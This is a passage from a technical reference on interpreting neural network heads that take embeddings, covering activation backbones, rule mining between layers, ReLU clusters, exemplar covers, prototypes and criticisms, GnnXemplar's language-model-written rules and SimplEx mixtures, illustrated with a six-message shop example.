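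The second is the face-naming head from the beginning of this reference, which takes FaceNet embeddings. Its backbones covered 31.1% of instances at first and 64.5% after five more patterns, with 51% overlap. So over a third of the photographs still didn't fit their group's backbone, even though Livanos and Davidson count an instance as covered if it activates just one connected part of the backbone that spans every layer. The integer program covered slightly more, 72%, with 55% overlap. Because the backbones share so many units, they do little to distinguish one person from another.

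### Flagging errors in bird recordings and faces

Livanos and Davidson also used the backbones as classifiers, assigning each instance to the class whose backbone its active units most resembled. They then used the backbones to find and correct the network's errors.

| | Bird recordings | FaceNet embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 12 |
| Network's median accuracy | 85.2% | 60% |
| Median accuracy of the backbones alone | 78.5% | 45% |
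| Share of errors flagged | nearly two thirds | 21.4% |
| Share of correct predictions flagged | 5% | 12.1% |
| Accuracy after correction | 91.3% | lower than the network's |

They take the backbones' accuracy as evidence that the explanation is faithful to the network. But accuracy measures how often the backbones match the correct labels, not how often they match the network. A bird classifier that is right 78.5% of the time could agree with one that is right 85.2% of the time on anywhere from 64% to 93% of recordings. For the faces, the possible range is 5% to 85%. The backbones also correctly classified some instances that the network got wrong, so the two disagree on some inputs.

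The program first checks whether an instance's active units look like those of a typical correct prediction of the class the network chose. If they don't, and they look like those of a typical error, it flags the prediction as an error.

For birds, the correction is to switch to the other class. Out of 1,000 recordings, the network gets about 148 wrong. The program flags about 99 of these, along with about 43 of the 852 correct ones. Switching all the flagged recordings would raise accuracy to about 90.8%, close to the 91.3% that Livanos and Davidson report. They trained ten versions of the network on different splits of the data, and accuracy rose by 5% to 7.3% in every one.

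The flags are much less useful for faces. Out of 1,000 photographs, the head gets about 400 wrong. The program flags about 86 of these and about 73 of the 600 correct ones, so about 54% of flagged predictions are wrong, compared with 40% of all predictions. To correct an error, the program must also pick the right name from the other 11. Livanos and Davidson built a backbone for each kind of confusion, such as mistaking one person's photographs for another's, and found that these could correct 33% of errors. If that rate holds for flagged errors, the program would fix about 28 predictions and make about 73 correct ones wrong.

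They suspect that the small amount of data caused this, since the bird networks had over 10,000 training recordings and some people in the face dataset had barely 50 photographs. They leave open whether the head's low accuracy or the number of classes matters more.

The encoder may be another cause. If it misplaced F among the delivery messages, as in the first section's example, F would activate only unit 2, as B and C do, and the program would not flag it.

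Some evidence from a very different setting suggests that errors have unusual activation patterns. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) records which neurons in a language model are active while it generates several answers to the same question. On a two-dimensional map of these patterns, the answers formed clusters, and incorrect answers tended to lie at the margins. Distances on such maps can be misleading, so this evidence is weak.

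### Only the digits became pictures

A list of the units in a backbone is no more readable than a list of coordinates. Livanos and Davidson made their backbones readable in only one of their three domains, MNIST's handwritten digits, where the network's input is an image. They used particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate images move towards the best ones found so far, to find an image that strongly activates the backbone's units but no other units. For the digit 5, different parts of the backbone produced images of the digit's head, middle and tail.

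These images look more convincing than they should, because the search could use only the top 40% of pixels for each class. A search restricted to the pixels people use to write a 5 will tend to produce something that looks like part of a 5.

For the face-naming head, the same search would produce an embedding that fits the backbone, but a person could not view it as an image. One could attach the encoder and search for a photograph instead, but Livanos and Davidson did not try this, and the result might not look like a face. Backbones can therefore indicate that a prediction made from an embedding looks suspicious, but they do not explain why in terms a person can understand.

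However, the table does record which photographs activate each unit. To interpret the backbone for one person's misnamed photographs, someone could compare those photographs side by side and might find, for example, that most were taken in profile. This would tie the backbone to instances without further computation.

### Rules between layers

A backbone belongs to a group that someone chose in advance, but *What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) uses an algorithm to find the groups. The method, ExplaiNN, searches for rules of the form X → Y, where X and Y are sets of units in different layers, meaning that the units in Y are usually active when those in X are. X can also be a set of class labels, which makes the start of a chain of rules readable.

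Listing every rule that holds often enough would give millions, so ExplaiNN searches for the set of rules that best compresses the activation data. It treats each unit as on or off and counts the bits needed to write down the rules and then the data with their help. Suppose a unit is on for 100 of 1,000 images. Specifying which 100 takes log₂ C(1000, 100), or about 464 bits. If 90 of them are among the 100 images of huskies, the rule "husky → this unit" reduces this to log₂ C(100, 90) + log₂ C(1000, 10), or about 122 bits. The rule itself takes far fewer bits than it saves, so ExplaiNN would keep it. Because activations are noisy, rules can also hold even if a few units are missing.

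On VGG-S, a network that classifies photographs, ExplaiNN found a rule linking seven dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five units in the last hidden layer. Fischer and colleagues generated an image that activates all five units together, and it showed the breeds' characteristic face. Images for the individual units gave little insight. Other rules separated what huskies and malamutes share from what distinguishes them, and three rules for Great Danes corresponded to dogs that look very different. The images for one chain of rules showed dogs from the side, the common view in the training photographs, which suggested overfitting.

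To test whether the rules matter to the network, Fischer and colleagues set the weights from the units in each class's rule to zero, one class at a time. Accuracy fell much further than when they zeroed the same number of random weights, and in most cases it fell to 0%. The network then often chose a related class, such as dumbbell instead of barbell. This shows that the units carry information needed for the classification. But random weights are an easy baseline to beat, and zeroing the weights from each class's most active units might have lowered accuracy as much.

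ExplaiNN could run on a head that names faces, and its rules linking names to hidden units would show which people the head treats alike. But Fischer and colleagues draw all their interpretations from generated images. If the input is an embedding, the rules lead back to its coordinates rather than to an image.

### Clusters of ReLU patterns

One might hope to avoid images by describing what the network computes. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, group inputs that switch on exactly the same units. Within such a cluster, every ReLU either passes its weighted sum on unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to a linear formula plus a constant. For one hidden layer, the score of an embedding u is

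w₂ᵀS(W₁u + b₁) + b₂ = ωᵀu + c, with ω = W₁ᵀSw₂.

Here W₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two layers, b₁ and b₂ are their constants, and S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive unit. Picchiotti and Gori read ω as the importance of each input feature within the cluster.

The messages fall into three clusters, according to which hidden units of the shop's network they activate. Messages A, B and C activate only unit 2, and their score is x − 4. D and E activate only unit 1, and their score is x − 1. F activates both units, and its score is 2x − 5. These formulas reproduce the network's scores exactly, while LIME only approximates them.

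The method can be informative when the inputs have names. Picchiotti and Gori trained a small network on ten true-or-false features, where the answer was "v₁ and v₃, or v₂ and not v₃" and the other seven features were noise. The network learned this perfectly and formed three clusters. One contained all the inputs with a negative answer, and the other two matched the two halves of the formula, with zero weight on v₂ in one and on v₁ in the other. When they removed a training penalty on large activations, accuracy stayed perfect but the network used eight clusters, one for each combination of the three relevant features. The clusters therefore showed that the network had found a less general solution, which could not be detected from its accuracy.

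They also trained a network to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, with 77% accuracy. One of its three clusters contained only men in third class, all predicted to die, and another contained only women in first class, all predicted to survive. Greater age raised the predicted chance of survival in the cluster of first-class women and lowered it in the other two.

With embeddings, the features are coordinates. The weights for F's cluster are (2, 0), and the 90-degree rotation from the first section changes them to (0, 2). Picchiotti and Gori warn that the weights are hard to interpret if the inputs are highly correlated or have very many dimensions, and embeddings often have both problems. The rotation does not change which instances are in each cluster, and for the Titanic network, the descriptions of the passengers in each cluster were what made the result easy to follow.

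A larger network may have too many clusters to describe. The face-naming head has 230 hidden units, so there are up to 2²³⁰ patterns, and nearly every photograph could have its own. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) uses a less strict comparison, the share of hidden units whose on/off state is the same for two inputs. It ranks the training examples by this similarity to a given input, to guide a search for training labels that are likely to affect the prediction. The same ranking would show a reader which photographs the head processes most like a given one.

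### Single units and principal components

Single units, which these methods use as their building blocks, may be the wrong choice. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared single units with a layer's principal components, each of which usually mixes many units. They collected activations from AlexNet, an image classifier, for a large sample of photographs. They then chose evenly spread points along each unit's axis and each component, and displayed real image patches whose activations lay close to each point.

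In their user study, 22 people saw two versions of each display, one in the right order and one shuffled, and had to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, they did better on average with components than with units. The first two fully connected layers, which most resemble the hidden layers of a head, had some of the largest gaps.

This result goes against *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which describes the lack of human interpretability as a major drawback of principal components, since PCA selects them only for the variance they capture. Both can be true, because spotting an orderly sequence is easier than explaining what changes along it. Components also span a wider range of activations than most units do, which may make the order of their patches easier to see.

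Dey and colleagues also measured completeness. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components account for 80% of the variance in the activations, while it takes 2,782 units to account for the same share. Some gap is expected, because no set of 42 directions can capture more variance than the first 42 components, by construction. But a gap this large means that the units' activations are strongly correlated and that a reader who studies a few dozen units will miss most of what the layer does. In most layers, removing the components with the highest variance also reduced accuracy more than removing the units with the highest variance.

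Principal components are limited because they must be at right angles to each other. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built an artificial layer of edge detectors that varied in three ways: frequency, angle and phase. Principal component analysis missed the variation in angle, while independent component analysis, which doesn't require right angles, found all three.

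In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study, with 481 participants, that used learned directions instead of principal components. For each of 80 units in an image network, they took the 300 images that activated it most and factorised its layer's activations into ten directions with no negative entries. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across those images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

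In the first experiment, on the network ResNet50, participants were right 83.5% of the time with directions and 78.8% with units. But Colin and colleagues noticed that people could sometimes succeed just by recognising the subject. If one set showed fish and the other monkeys, a new monkey was easy to rule out, whatever the unit responded to. When they repeated the experiment with contrasting images from the same or related categories, the gap widened, with participants right 85.1% of the time with directions and 76.2% with units. On a second network, VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. Directions were also easier to recognise in deeper layers, but the link with depth was not statistically significant for units. The directions influenced the networks' outputs at least as much as the matching units did.

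Learned directions have a clear but moderate advantage over single units, which are still fairly readable. Both studies used image networks, so it is unclear how well this applies to a head on embeddings.

Backbones and ExplaiNN also combine units, which may partly compensate for the weakness of single units. However, the units they combine may be among the harder ones to interpret. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that the more closely a unit's activity follows the average of the others, the less interpretable the unit tends to be. This result concerns activity over all images rather than within one group, so it is not a finding about backbones, but it is a reason for caution about labelling a backbone's units one at a time.

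### Naming units through instances

Recent work tries to name hidden units automatically from the instances, instead of relying on the viewer's judgement. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) explains the 32 hidden units of a sound classifier. For each unit, it uses heuristic cutoffs to collect the recordings that reach at least 60% of the unit's maximum activation and those that stay below 20%, then searches for a combination of tags that separates the two sets. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applies a similar procedure to 64 units of an image classifier with 92.7% validation accuracy, and produces labels such as "snowy mountain" and "crosswalk". Both procedures need tagged instances but not a readable network input, so both could run on a head that takes embeddings.

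An automatically generated name for a hidden unit can sound more certain than it is. In *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026), a language model names a unit by comparing the names of the classes that switch it on with the names of those that switch it off. For one unit, it contrasted "Terrestrial Woodland Foragers" with aquatic, marine and aerial specialists, and the images seemed to fit. But the model saw only class names, and a language model can usually find some difference between two lists, even random ones. A fairer test would be to predict the unit's state for new classes from the name alone.

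A unit's name can correctly describe what activates it without describing how it affects the output. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) separates these two kinds of explanation. In the shop's network, "delivery problems" would be an accurate name for unit 2, but we would still need the unit's weight of −1 to know that it counts against billing.

Hidden units can therefore show which instances the head processes in the same way, in more detail than its predictions do. For example, the head sends both F and D to billing, but only F activates unit 2. Finding what the instances in such a group have in common is a separate step. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) describes the on/off patterns of each class of digits by exact algebraic constraints, but still has to relate the units to images to explain what the constraints mean in practice. A head that takes embeddings receives no images, so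 interpreting its units requires the photographs, recordings or messages behind the embeddings.

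## How can a few real instances explain a whole set of embeddings?

A set of embeddings may come from thousands of photographs or messages, far more than anyone will look at. One solution is to show a few of them, called exemplars, and say which others each one represents. Davidson and colleagues do this for clusterings. They fix a coverage radius ε, and an instance explains every instance whose embedding lies within ε of its own. A set of exemplars explains a cluster if every member's embedding lies within ε of at least one exemplar's embedding.

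They appeal to the exemplar school in psychology, which holds that people sort new things into categories by comparing them with instances they remember. The theory is a reason to show people exemplars, but it doesn't guarantee that people will understand a clustering from a handful of them. Exemplars also have a practical advantage over centroids, because the shop's staff can read them. The centroid of the shop's three billing messages is (4.33, 1.33), which doesn't correspond to any message a customer wrote.

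### Covering the six messages

The simplest way to choose exemplars is greedy. Pick the message that explains the most messages, then the one that explains the most of those still unexplained, and continue until none are left. The result depends heavily on ε:

| ε | Exemplars, in the order chosen | Messages that the head treats differently from their exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, D, F | none |
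| 2 | C, D | F |
| 3.2 | F | A, B, C |

At ε = 1, B ("My order is late") explains A, B and C, and D ("I was charged twice") explains D and E. F has no neighbour within 1, so it must be its own exemplar. If the staff will read only two messages, F stays unexplained.

At ε = 2, C ("Where is my delivery?") explains four messages, including F, and D explains the rest. F is equally close to D, but the greedy method counts it as explained once it picks C, so a delivery question stands for a message that the head sends to billing. A ("My parcel never arrived") and D also cover everything at this radius, and each stands only for messages that the head handles the same way as the exemplar. Both covers have two exemplars, so the definition doesn't favour the better one.

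At ε = 3.2, F ("I was charged for a delivery that never came") covers all six messages by itself. It is a fair one-line summary of the shop's mail, but it doesn't show how the head divides the messages.

Rotating the embeddings changes none of these covers, but stretching the space does. If we multiply every second coordinate by 10, as in the first section, F becomes the best exemplar at ε = 2 and explains both C and D.

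### Two algorithms and their guarantees

You can try every possible set of exemplars when there are only six messages. Davidson and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard even for a single cluster, so no known method is both exact and fast on every large dataset.

Finding the smallest set of exemplars is hard, as an example with friendships shows. In a space with enough dimensions, each person in a group can be represented by a point, with friends exactly 1 apart and other pairs slightly farther apart. With ε = 1, a set of exemplars is a set of people such that everyone else has a friend in it. Finding the smallest such set is the dominating set problem, a standard NP-hard problem, so a fast exact method for choosing exemplars would solve that problem too.

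Davidson and colleagues therefore use approximations. Both of their algorithms start by dividing the data into k clusters with a method due to Gonzalez:

1. Take any instance as the first centre.
2. Add the instance that lies farthest from all the centres so far, and repeat until there are k centres.
3. Put every instance in the cluster of its nearest centre.

If k = 2 and the first centre is A, the next centre is E, and the clusters are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. The diameter of a cluster is the largest distance between two of its members. Here the larger diameter is 2.24, the distance between E and F, and no other division into two clusters makes the larger diameter smaller.

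Gonzalez's method may not find the best division, but its largest cluster diameter is at most twice the smallest possible value, D*. Let r be the largest distance from any instance to its nearest centre. That instance and the k centres are k + 1 points, all at least r apart. Any division into k clusters must put two of these points in the same cluster, so D* is at least r. In Gonzalez's clusters, every member lies within r of its centre, so two members of the same cluster are at most 2r apart, and 2r is at most 2D*.

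The algorithms then choose exemplars, but they stop at different points. One runs the greedy cover until every instance has an exemplar. For this algorithm, Davidson and colleagues prove that no cluster's diameter exceeds 2(D* + ε) and that the number of exemplars is O(N* log n), where n is the number of instances and N* is the smallest number of exemplars needed. The extra 2ε allows for moving instances between clusters so that each one shares a cluster with its exemplar. An instance that moves lies within ε of one already in its new cluster, so two such instances are at most ε + 2D* + ε apart.

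The logarithm comes from how much each greedy choice explains. Suppose the smallest set that explains all n instances has N* exemplars. At every step, these exemplars together explain all the remaining instances, so at least one of them explains at least 1/N* of the remainder. The greedy choice does at least as well. After t choices, at most n(1 − 1/N*)ᵗ ≤ n·e^(−t/N*) instances are therefore unexplained, and this bound drops below one once t passes N* ln n. For 1,000 instances, the greedy cover is at most about seven times as large as the smallest one.

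The other algorithm takes a fixed budget of b exemplars and explains as many instances as it can. Davidson and colleagues prove that it has the same 63% guarantee as SP-LIME, but for the number of instances explained. By similar reasoning, each of the b choices closes at least 1/b of the remaining gap to the best coverage, so less than 1/e of the original gap is left at the end.

These are worst-case guarantees, and they can be very loose. For the shop's messages with k = 2 and ε = 1, the diameter bound is 2(2.24 + 1) = 6.5. The two most distant messages, A and E, are 5.4 apart, so even putting all six messages in one cluster would satisfy the bound. The guarantees also depend on ε, which someone has to choose. With a radius of 2, for example, the only way to judge whether messages 2 apart are similar enough for one to explain the other is to read some pairs.

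### When closeness carries over to predictions

Exemplar clustering explains how the data are arranged, but it can misrepresent a head that takes the same embeddings as input, as the cover by C and D shows. To explain the head with exemplars, we need to know when the head's prediction for an exemplar also holds for the instances around it.

Suppose the head computes a score s(u) for an embedding u and sends the message to billing if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The head has Lipschitz constant L if its score never changes by more than L times the distance moved:

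|s(u) − s(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v.

If an exemplar e explains v, then ‖e − v‖ ≤ ε, so their scores differ by at most Lε. If the exemplar's score is more than Lε away from τ, every instance it explains, including those not yet seen, therefore gets the same prediction. With more than two classes, if every class score has constant L, the exemplar's highest class score must exceed its second highest by more than 2Lε, because one can fall by Lε while the other rises by Lε.

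The shop's head scores a message by its first coordinate, so L = 1, and τ = 2.5. At ε = 2, an exemplar's score must therefore be more than 2 away from 2.5. A, D and E qualify, each with a margin of 2.5. B and C fail, each with a margin of 1.5. C misrepresents F. B explains no billing message at this radius, but a new message at (2.9, 0) would lie within 2 of B and go to billing. The cover by A and D is therefore better than the one by B and D, even though both match the head on all six messages.

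For a linear head, L is the length of the weight vector. For a ReLU network, multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector gives an upper bound on L, but this bound may be far too high. Even the exact L can give too cautious a limit, because it is the score's steepest slope anywhere. The two-unit network in the previous section makes the same decisions as the threshold, but its score rises by 2 per unit of distance at its steepest. At ε = 2, Lε is 4, so D's score of 4 no longer exceeds it, although every point within 2 of D still goes to billing. A random forest has no finite L, since its output jumps when a coordinate crosses one of its thresholds.

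The cover can also take the head's predictions into account by letting an exemplar explain an instance only if the two are within ε of each other and the head gives both the same prediction. This amounts to covering each predicted class separately. For the shop at ε = 2, any one of A, B and C covers all the non-billing messages, and only D covers all the billing ones, so two exemplars are still enough. Other data could require more, especially where two predicted classes overlap. This method works for any head, including a random forest, but it guarantees agreement only on the instances used to build the cover.

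Exemplars labelled with the head's predictions can also serve as a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates the head. It gives a new message the prediction of its nearest exemplar. With A and D as exemplars, it predicts billing if the message is closer to "I was charged twice" than to "My parcel never arrived". The boundary is the line 5x + y = 13. As y goes from 0 to 2, the range in the table of messages, x on this line falls from 2.6 to 2.2, which is close to the head's own boundary at x = 2.5. With C and D, the boundary would be at x = 3, and F would lie exactly on it.

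This surrogate is a global explanation in the sense of the first section. Its complexity is the number of exemplars, and we can measure its fidelity on held-out messages. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) assess explanations of this type, which use a network's output on a cluster's representative as a proxy for its output on the whole cluster. They credit these explanations with being testable and with having a complexity that can be adjusted by changing the number of clusters. But they expect the proxy to be inaccurate for complex models and possibly vulnerable to outliers, and they note that it doesn't describe the causal steps that produce the network's output. That last objection matters more for repairing the head than for predicting what it will do.

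### Tests on a novel and on photographs

Davidson and colleagues tested their exemplars on the Harry Potter sentences and the politicians' photographs mentioned in the first section. They treated the exemplar sentences as a summary of the novel and compared it with summaries written by people, using ROUGE-1, which counts the single words that two texts share. They did the same with a competing summary made by ranking sentences. Against one of the human summaries, the exemplars scored 34.11 and the ranking scored 28.31. Davidson and colleagues report this gain as 17%, which is the difference divided by the higher score, but the gain relative to the ranking is 20%.

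This suggests that the exemplars include many of the words that people consider worth mentioning. It is weak evidence that the exemplars explain a cluster, because ROUGE-1 ignores word order and would give a good score to a jumble of the right names. Nobody tested whether people could tell from the exemplars what a cluster contained.

The test on images comes closer to that. Davidson and colleagues used 40 photographs of each of the three politicians and let a k-nearest-neighbour classifier stand in for a person who learns from examples. Such a classifier labels a new photograph by a vote among the k known points closest to it. They gave it one of three sets of points to learn from:

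| What the classifier learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exemplars | 48.3% |
| Centroids | 44.0% |
| All points | 42.0% |

A few real photographs did at least as well as computed averages, which is encouraging because a person can look at the photographs. But the differences are too small to rank the three results. Davidson and colleagues averaged over five splits of the data and reported no error bars. If the classifier had made one prediction for each of the 120 photographs, an accuracy near 48% would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between exemplars and centroids. All three results are also low, since guessing among three equally common politicians would be right a third of the time.

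Another drawback of using the classifier as a stand-in for people is that it relies on distances between embeddings, which the exemplars are meant to spare people from using. A person shown the same photographs would compare hairstyles, expressions and backgrounds. They might do much better than the classifier or find similarities that have nothing to do with the clustering, and only a test with people could show which.

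### Prototypes and criticisms

Covering is one of several ways to pick representative instances. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) groups it with k-medoids clustering and methods that match the distribution of the data, and calls the selected instances prototypes. K-medoids minimises the total distance from each instance to its nearest medoid. In the shop example, it selects B and D when asked for two medoids. Because it minimises a total, it can leave a single unusual instance very far from any medoid, which a full cover does not allow.

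Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, also selects criticisms, which are instances that the prototypes represent badly. It measures how well m prototypes z match n instances x by the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) writes as

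MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here k is a kernel, a function that returns a high value for similar instances. The first term raises MMD² when prototypes resemble each other, and the middle term lowers it when prototypes resemble many instances. The last term doesn't depend on the prototypes. MMD-critic starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the instance that lowers MMD² the most.

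To find the criticisms, it uses a witness function, which subtracts an instance's average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to the whole dataset. A value far from zero means that the prototypes overrepresent or underrepresent the data around that instance.

With k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two embeddings, the first two prototypes for the six messages are B and D. Among the other messages, F has the largest witness value, 0.13, with C next at 0.05, so F is the criticism. The budgeted cover at ε = 1 also selected B and D and left F unexplained. A shop manager who saw only B and D would think the mail consisted of delivery questions and payment complaints. With F added, they would see that some messages are both.

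In a pilot study described in *SAMOSA* (2025), people classified instances most accurately when they had seen both prototypes and criticisms. The study tested people rather than a stand-in for them, but a pilot isn't conclusive, and the examples explained a dataset rather than a head trained on it. Still, showing what a summary leaves out takes little effort, and anyone using a budgeted cover could do this by listing a few of the unexplained instances.

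Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, extend MMD-critic by giving each prototype a weight that indicates its importance. If w is the list of weights, K the table of kernel values between instances, and μ the list of each instance's average similarity to the dataset, they maximise

l(w) = wᵀμ − ½ wᵀKw, with no negative weights and at most m positive ones.

At each step, ProtoDash adds the instance j with the largest gradient μⱼ − (Kw)ⱼ, which is the instance's average similarity to the data minus the similarity the prototypes already account for. It then recalculates all the weights. With the same kernel as before, it picks B, then D, then F, and their weights are 0.37, 0.27 and 0.17. The greedy cover at ε = 1 chose the same three messages. Its groups had three messages for B, two for D and one for F, so the weights are in the same order as the group sizes.

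The 63% guarantee relies on the property that adding an instance to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one. Unequal weights break this property, but Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that a weaker form of it still holds and gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on the kernel values. ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another, so a company could describe private messages using similar ones that it is free to publish.

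Neither method uses a radius, so neither specifies which instances a prototype represents, and the Lipschitz argument does not apply. Both also ignore the head unless one runs them separately on each predicted class.

### Exemplars with written rules

The shop's staff could look at D and the messages close to it, but they would still have to work out what these messages have in common. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) automates this step by having a language model write a rule for each exemplar. It explains graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network of linked items. In one of its datasets, each node is a computer science paper, each link is a citation, and the task is to predict the paper's topic. The neural network computes each node's embedding from the features of that node and of the nodes within a few links of it. The raw instance is therefore a paper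 together with its surroundings in the citation network.

Their method, GnnXemplar, covers each predicted class separately, but uses nearest neighbours instead of a radius. For each node u, it finds the k nodes closest to u in embedding space among those with the same predicted class. Node v can then represent its reverse k-nearest neighbours, which are all the nodes that have v on their lists. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the node that represents the most nodes still without an exemplar. Armgaan and colleagues stop it when 95% of nodes have one. They prove that for a fixed number of exemplars, the algorithm has the same 63% guarantee as the budgeted cover.

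In the shop with k = 1, B is the nearest message in its class to both A and C, and D is the nearest to both E and F. The method would pick B and D first, and F would get a billing message as its exemplar without anyone choosing ε. The disadvantage is that every node has k nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so an isolated instance may count as represented by an exemplar that barely resembles it. A cover with a small radius would have shown that nothing similar exists.

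Finding the neighbours of every node takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes. Armgaan and colleagues show that a random sample is enough to estimate the share of nodes an exemplar represents. An estimate within θ of the true share, with probability at least 1 − δ, requires ln(2/δ)(2 + θ)/θ² sampled nodes, whatever the size of the graph. When θ and δ are both 0.05, that is about 3,000 nodes. On a graph of 11,701 Wikipedia articles, choosing exemplars took 690 seconds with all the nodes and as little as 0.7 seconds with a small sample, and samples of 5 to 10% gave explanations of nearly the same fidelity as the full set.

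For each exemplar, the language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash in their experiments) writes the rule as follows:

1. The program samples 50 nodes that the exemplar represents and 50 that it doesn't, and sets aside 40% of them for validation.
2. It summarises each node for the language model. The summary contains the node's features, the classes that the neural network predicts for the nodes around it, and how far the surrounding nodes' features are from the exemplar's.
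3. The language model writes a short Python function that should return "true" for the represented nodes and "false" for the others.
4. The program runs the function and reports the nodes on which it fails, and the language model revises it. This continues until the function is at least 95% accurate on the validation nodes or five rounds have passed.
5. The language model translates the function into English.

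A node satisfies the explanation of a class if it satisfies the rule of at least one of the class's exemplars. The topic "Rule Learning" has two exemplars. Their combined code accepts a paper if it contains a phrase such as "inductive logic programming" or "hypothesis space", or if over 70% of its direct neighbours and over half of the papers two links away belong to Rule Learning. A computer scientist could quickly judge whether this test is sensible.

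### How faithful are the rules?

Armgaan and colleagues compared the rules with the neural networks' predictions on test nodes from eight graphs. Fidelity, the share of nodes on which the two agree, ranged from 0.78 to 0.93. None of three earlier methods exceeded 0.56, and on many of the graphs they ran out of memory or produced no usable rule. Those methods were made for classifying small graphs such as molecules, so they were easy to beat here. The ablations are more informative. Fidelity fell when the researchers replaced the exemplars with random nodes of the same class or made the language model write the rule in a single attempt.

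The fidelity scores are consistent with a test that has equal numbers of nodes inside and outside the class, where guessing would score 0.50. One of the earlier methods had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and a fidelity of 0.50 on two of the graphs, which is what a rule that always returns "true" would get on such a test. GnnXemplar's own scores also fit this kind of test. On a real graph with 40 classes, where most nodes lie outside any given class, the same rules would produce more false alarms for every correct match. Recall was also uneven. On the Wikipedia graph, the rules were almost always right when they assigned a node to a class, but they found only 58% of the nodes that the network put there.

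The fidelity figures are for the Python functions, but readers get an English summary, sometimes with vague phrases such as "occasional focus on" certain terms. Nobody measured how often a person following the summary would agree with the network. The conditions about neighbours also refer to the classes the network predicts for them, so to apply "most of its neighbours are Rule Learning papers" to a new paper, one first has to run the network on those neighbours.

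One result suggests that such rules can reveal a fault in the model. On a graph of users of a question-and-answer site, the network had to predict who would remain active. In the data, inactive users are mostly linked to active ones. According to the rule for inactive users, at least half of their neighbours are inactive, yet the rule agreed well with the network's predictions. Armgaan and colleagues examined those predictions and found that the network was labelling active neighbours of inactive users as inactive. It had learned the wrong pattern, probably because most users are active and linked to one another. The rule's mismatch with the data was not a flaw in the explanation, because the rule was meant to describe the model.

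The same rule also shows where the method stops working. Its other condition is that the user has "feature profiles closely matching the exemplar node 11757". The features in this graph are mostly averaged word embeddings of the users' profile texts, so the language model received lists of numbers. In an early attempt, it wrote a rule that compared one coordinate with 3.0. The final rule mentions no coordinates, but it identifies the exemplar only by its node number. If the summaries had contained the profile texts, the language model could have looked for words the users share, as it did with the papers.

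For a head on embeddings, the remedy would be to choose the exemplars in embedding space and give the language model the raw instances. Given the messages that D represents alongside other messages, the language model might propose the rule "mentions a charge or a refund". The shop could check this rule against the head's predictions for new messages without referring to coordinates. Armgaan and colleagues tested only graph networks, so we don't yet know how well this would work with sentences or photographs.

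They also surveyed 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering. Each person chose five times between a written rule and a drawing of part of the graph, both explaining the same network. Participants preferred the written rule in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the drawing. The preference was statistically significant on all but one question, which split 36 to 24 and had a deliberately small and simple drawing.

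The researchers left features such as keywords out of the written rules because a drawing can't show them. This made the comparison fairer, but participants judged poorer rules than the method normally produces. More importantly, the survey measured which format people like. It didn't ask anyone to predict what the network would do, and neither format showed people exemplars to examine. Only the fidelity scores therefore support GnnXemplar's choice of exemplars, and whether seeing the exemplars helps people understand a model better is still an open question.

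## Can an embedding be explained as a mixture of known instances?

An exemplar represents the messages near it, which works badly for a message between two groups. F ("I was charged for a delivery that never came") lies exactly halfway between C ("Where is my delivery?") and D ("I was charged twice"), yet the greedy cover with a radius of 2 represented it by C alone. We could instead describe F as half C and half D.

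### How SimplEx finds a mixture

Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, introduced SimplEx, a method that finds such mixtures. The user first chooses a corpus, the set of known instances that may appear in explanations. The corpus need not come from the training data, so a doctor could use patients she has treated. SimplEx then explains an instance in four steps:

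1. It computes the instance's embedding u and the embeddings u₁, …, uₘ of the m corpus instances.
2. It searches for weights w₁, …, wₘ that minimise the distance between u and the mixture Σ w_c u_c. No weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to one. A penalty can push all but the K largest weights to zero.
3. It reports the distance that remains, called the residual.
4. It traces each corpus instance's contribution back to the input features.

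The residual shows whether a mixture of corpus messages can match the embedding being explained. If the shop's corpus contains only A, B and C, the best "mixture" for F is C alone, with a residual of 2. Adding D reduces the residual to zero. But a residual of zero only means that F lies between corpus messages. The nearest one is still 2 away, so the residual can't replace a coverage radius.

If the head is linear, the same weights also explain the embedding's score. C scores 1 and D scores 5, so half of each gives 3, which is F's score. If the residual is r, the mixture's score is off by at most L × r, where L is the Lipschitz constant from the previous section.

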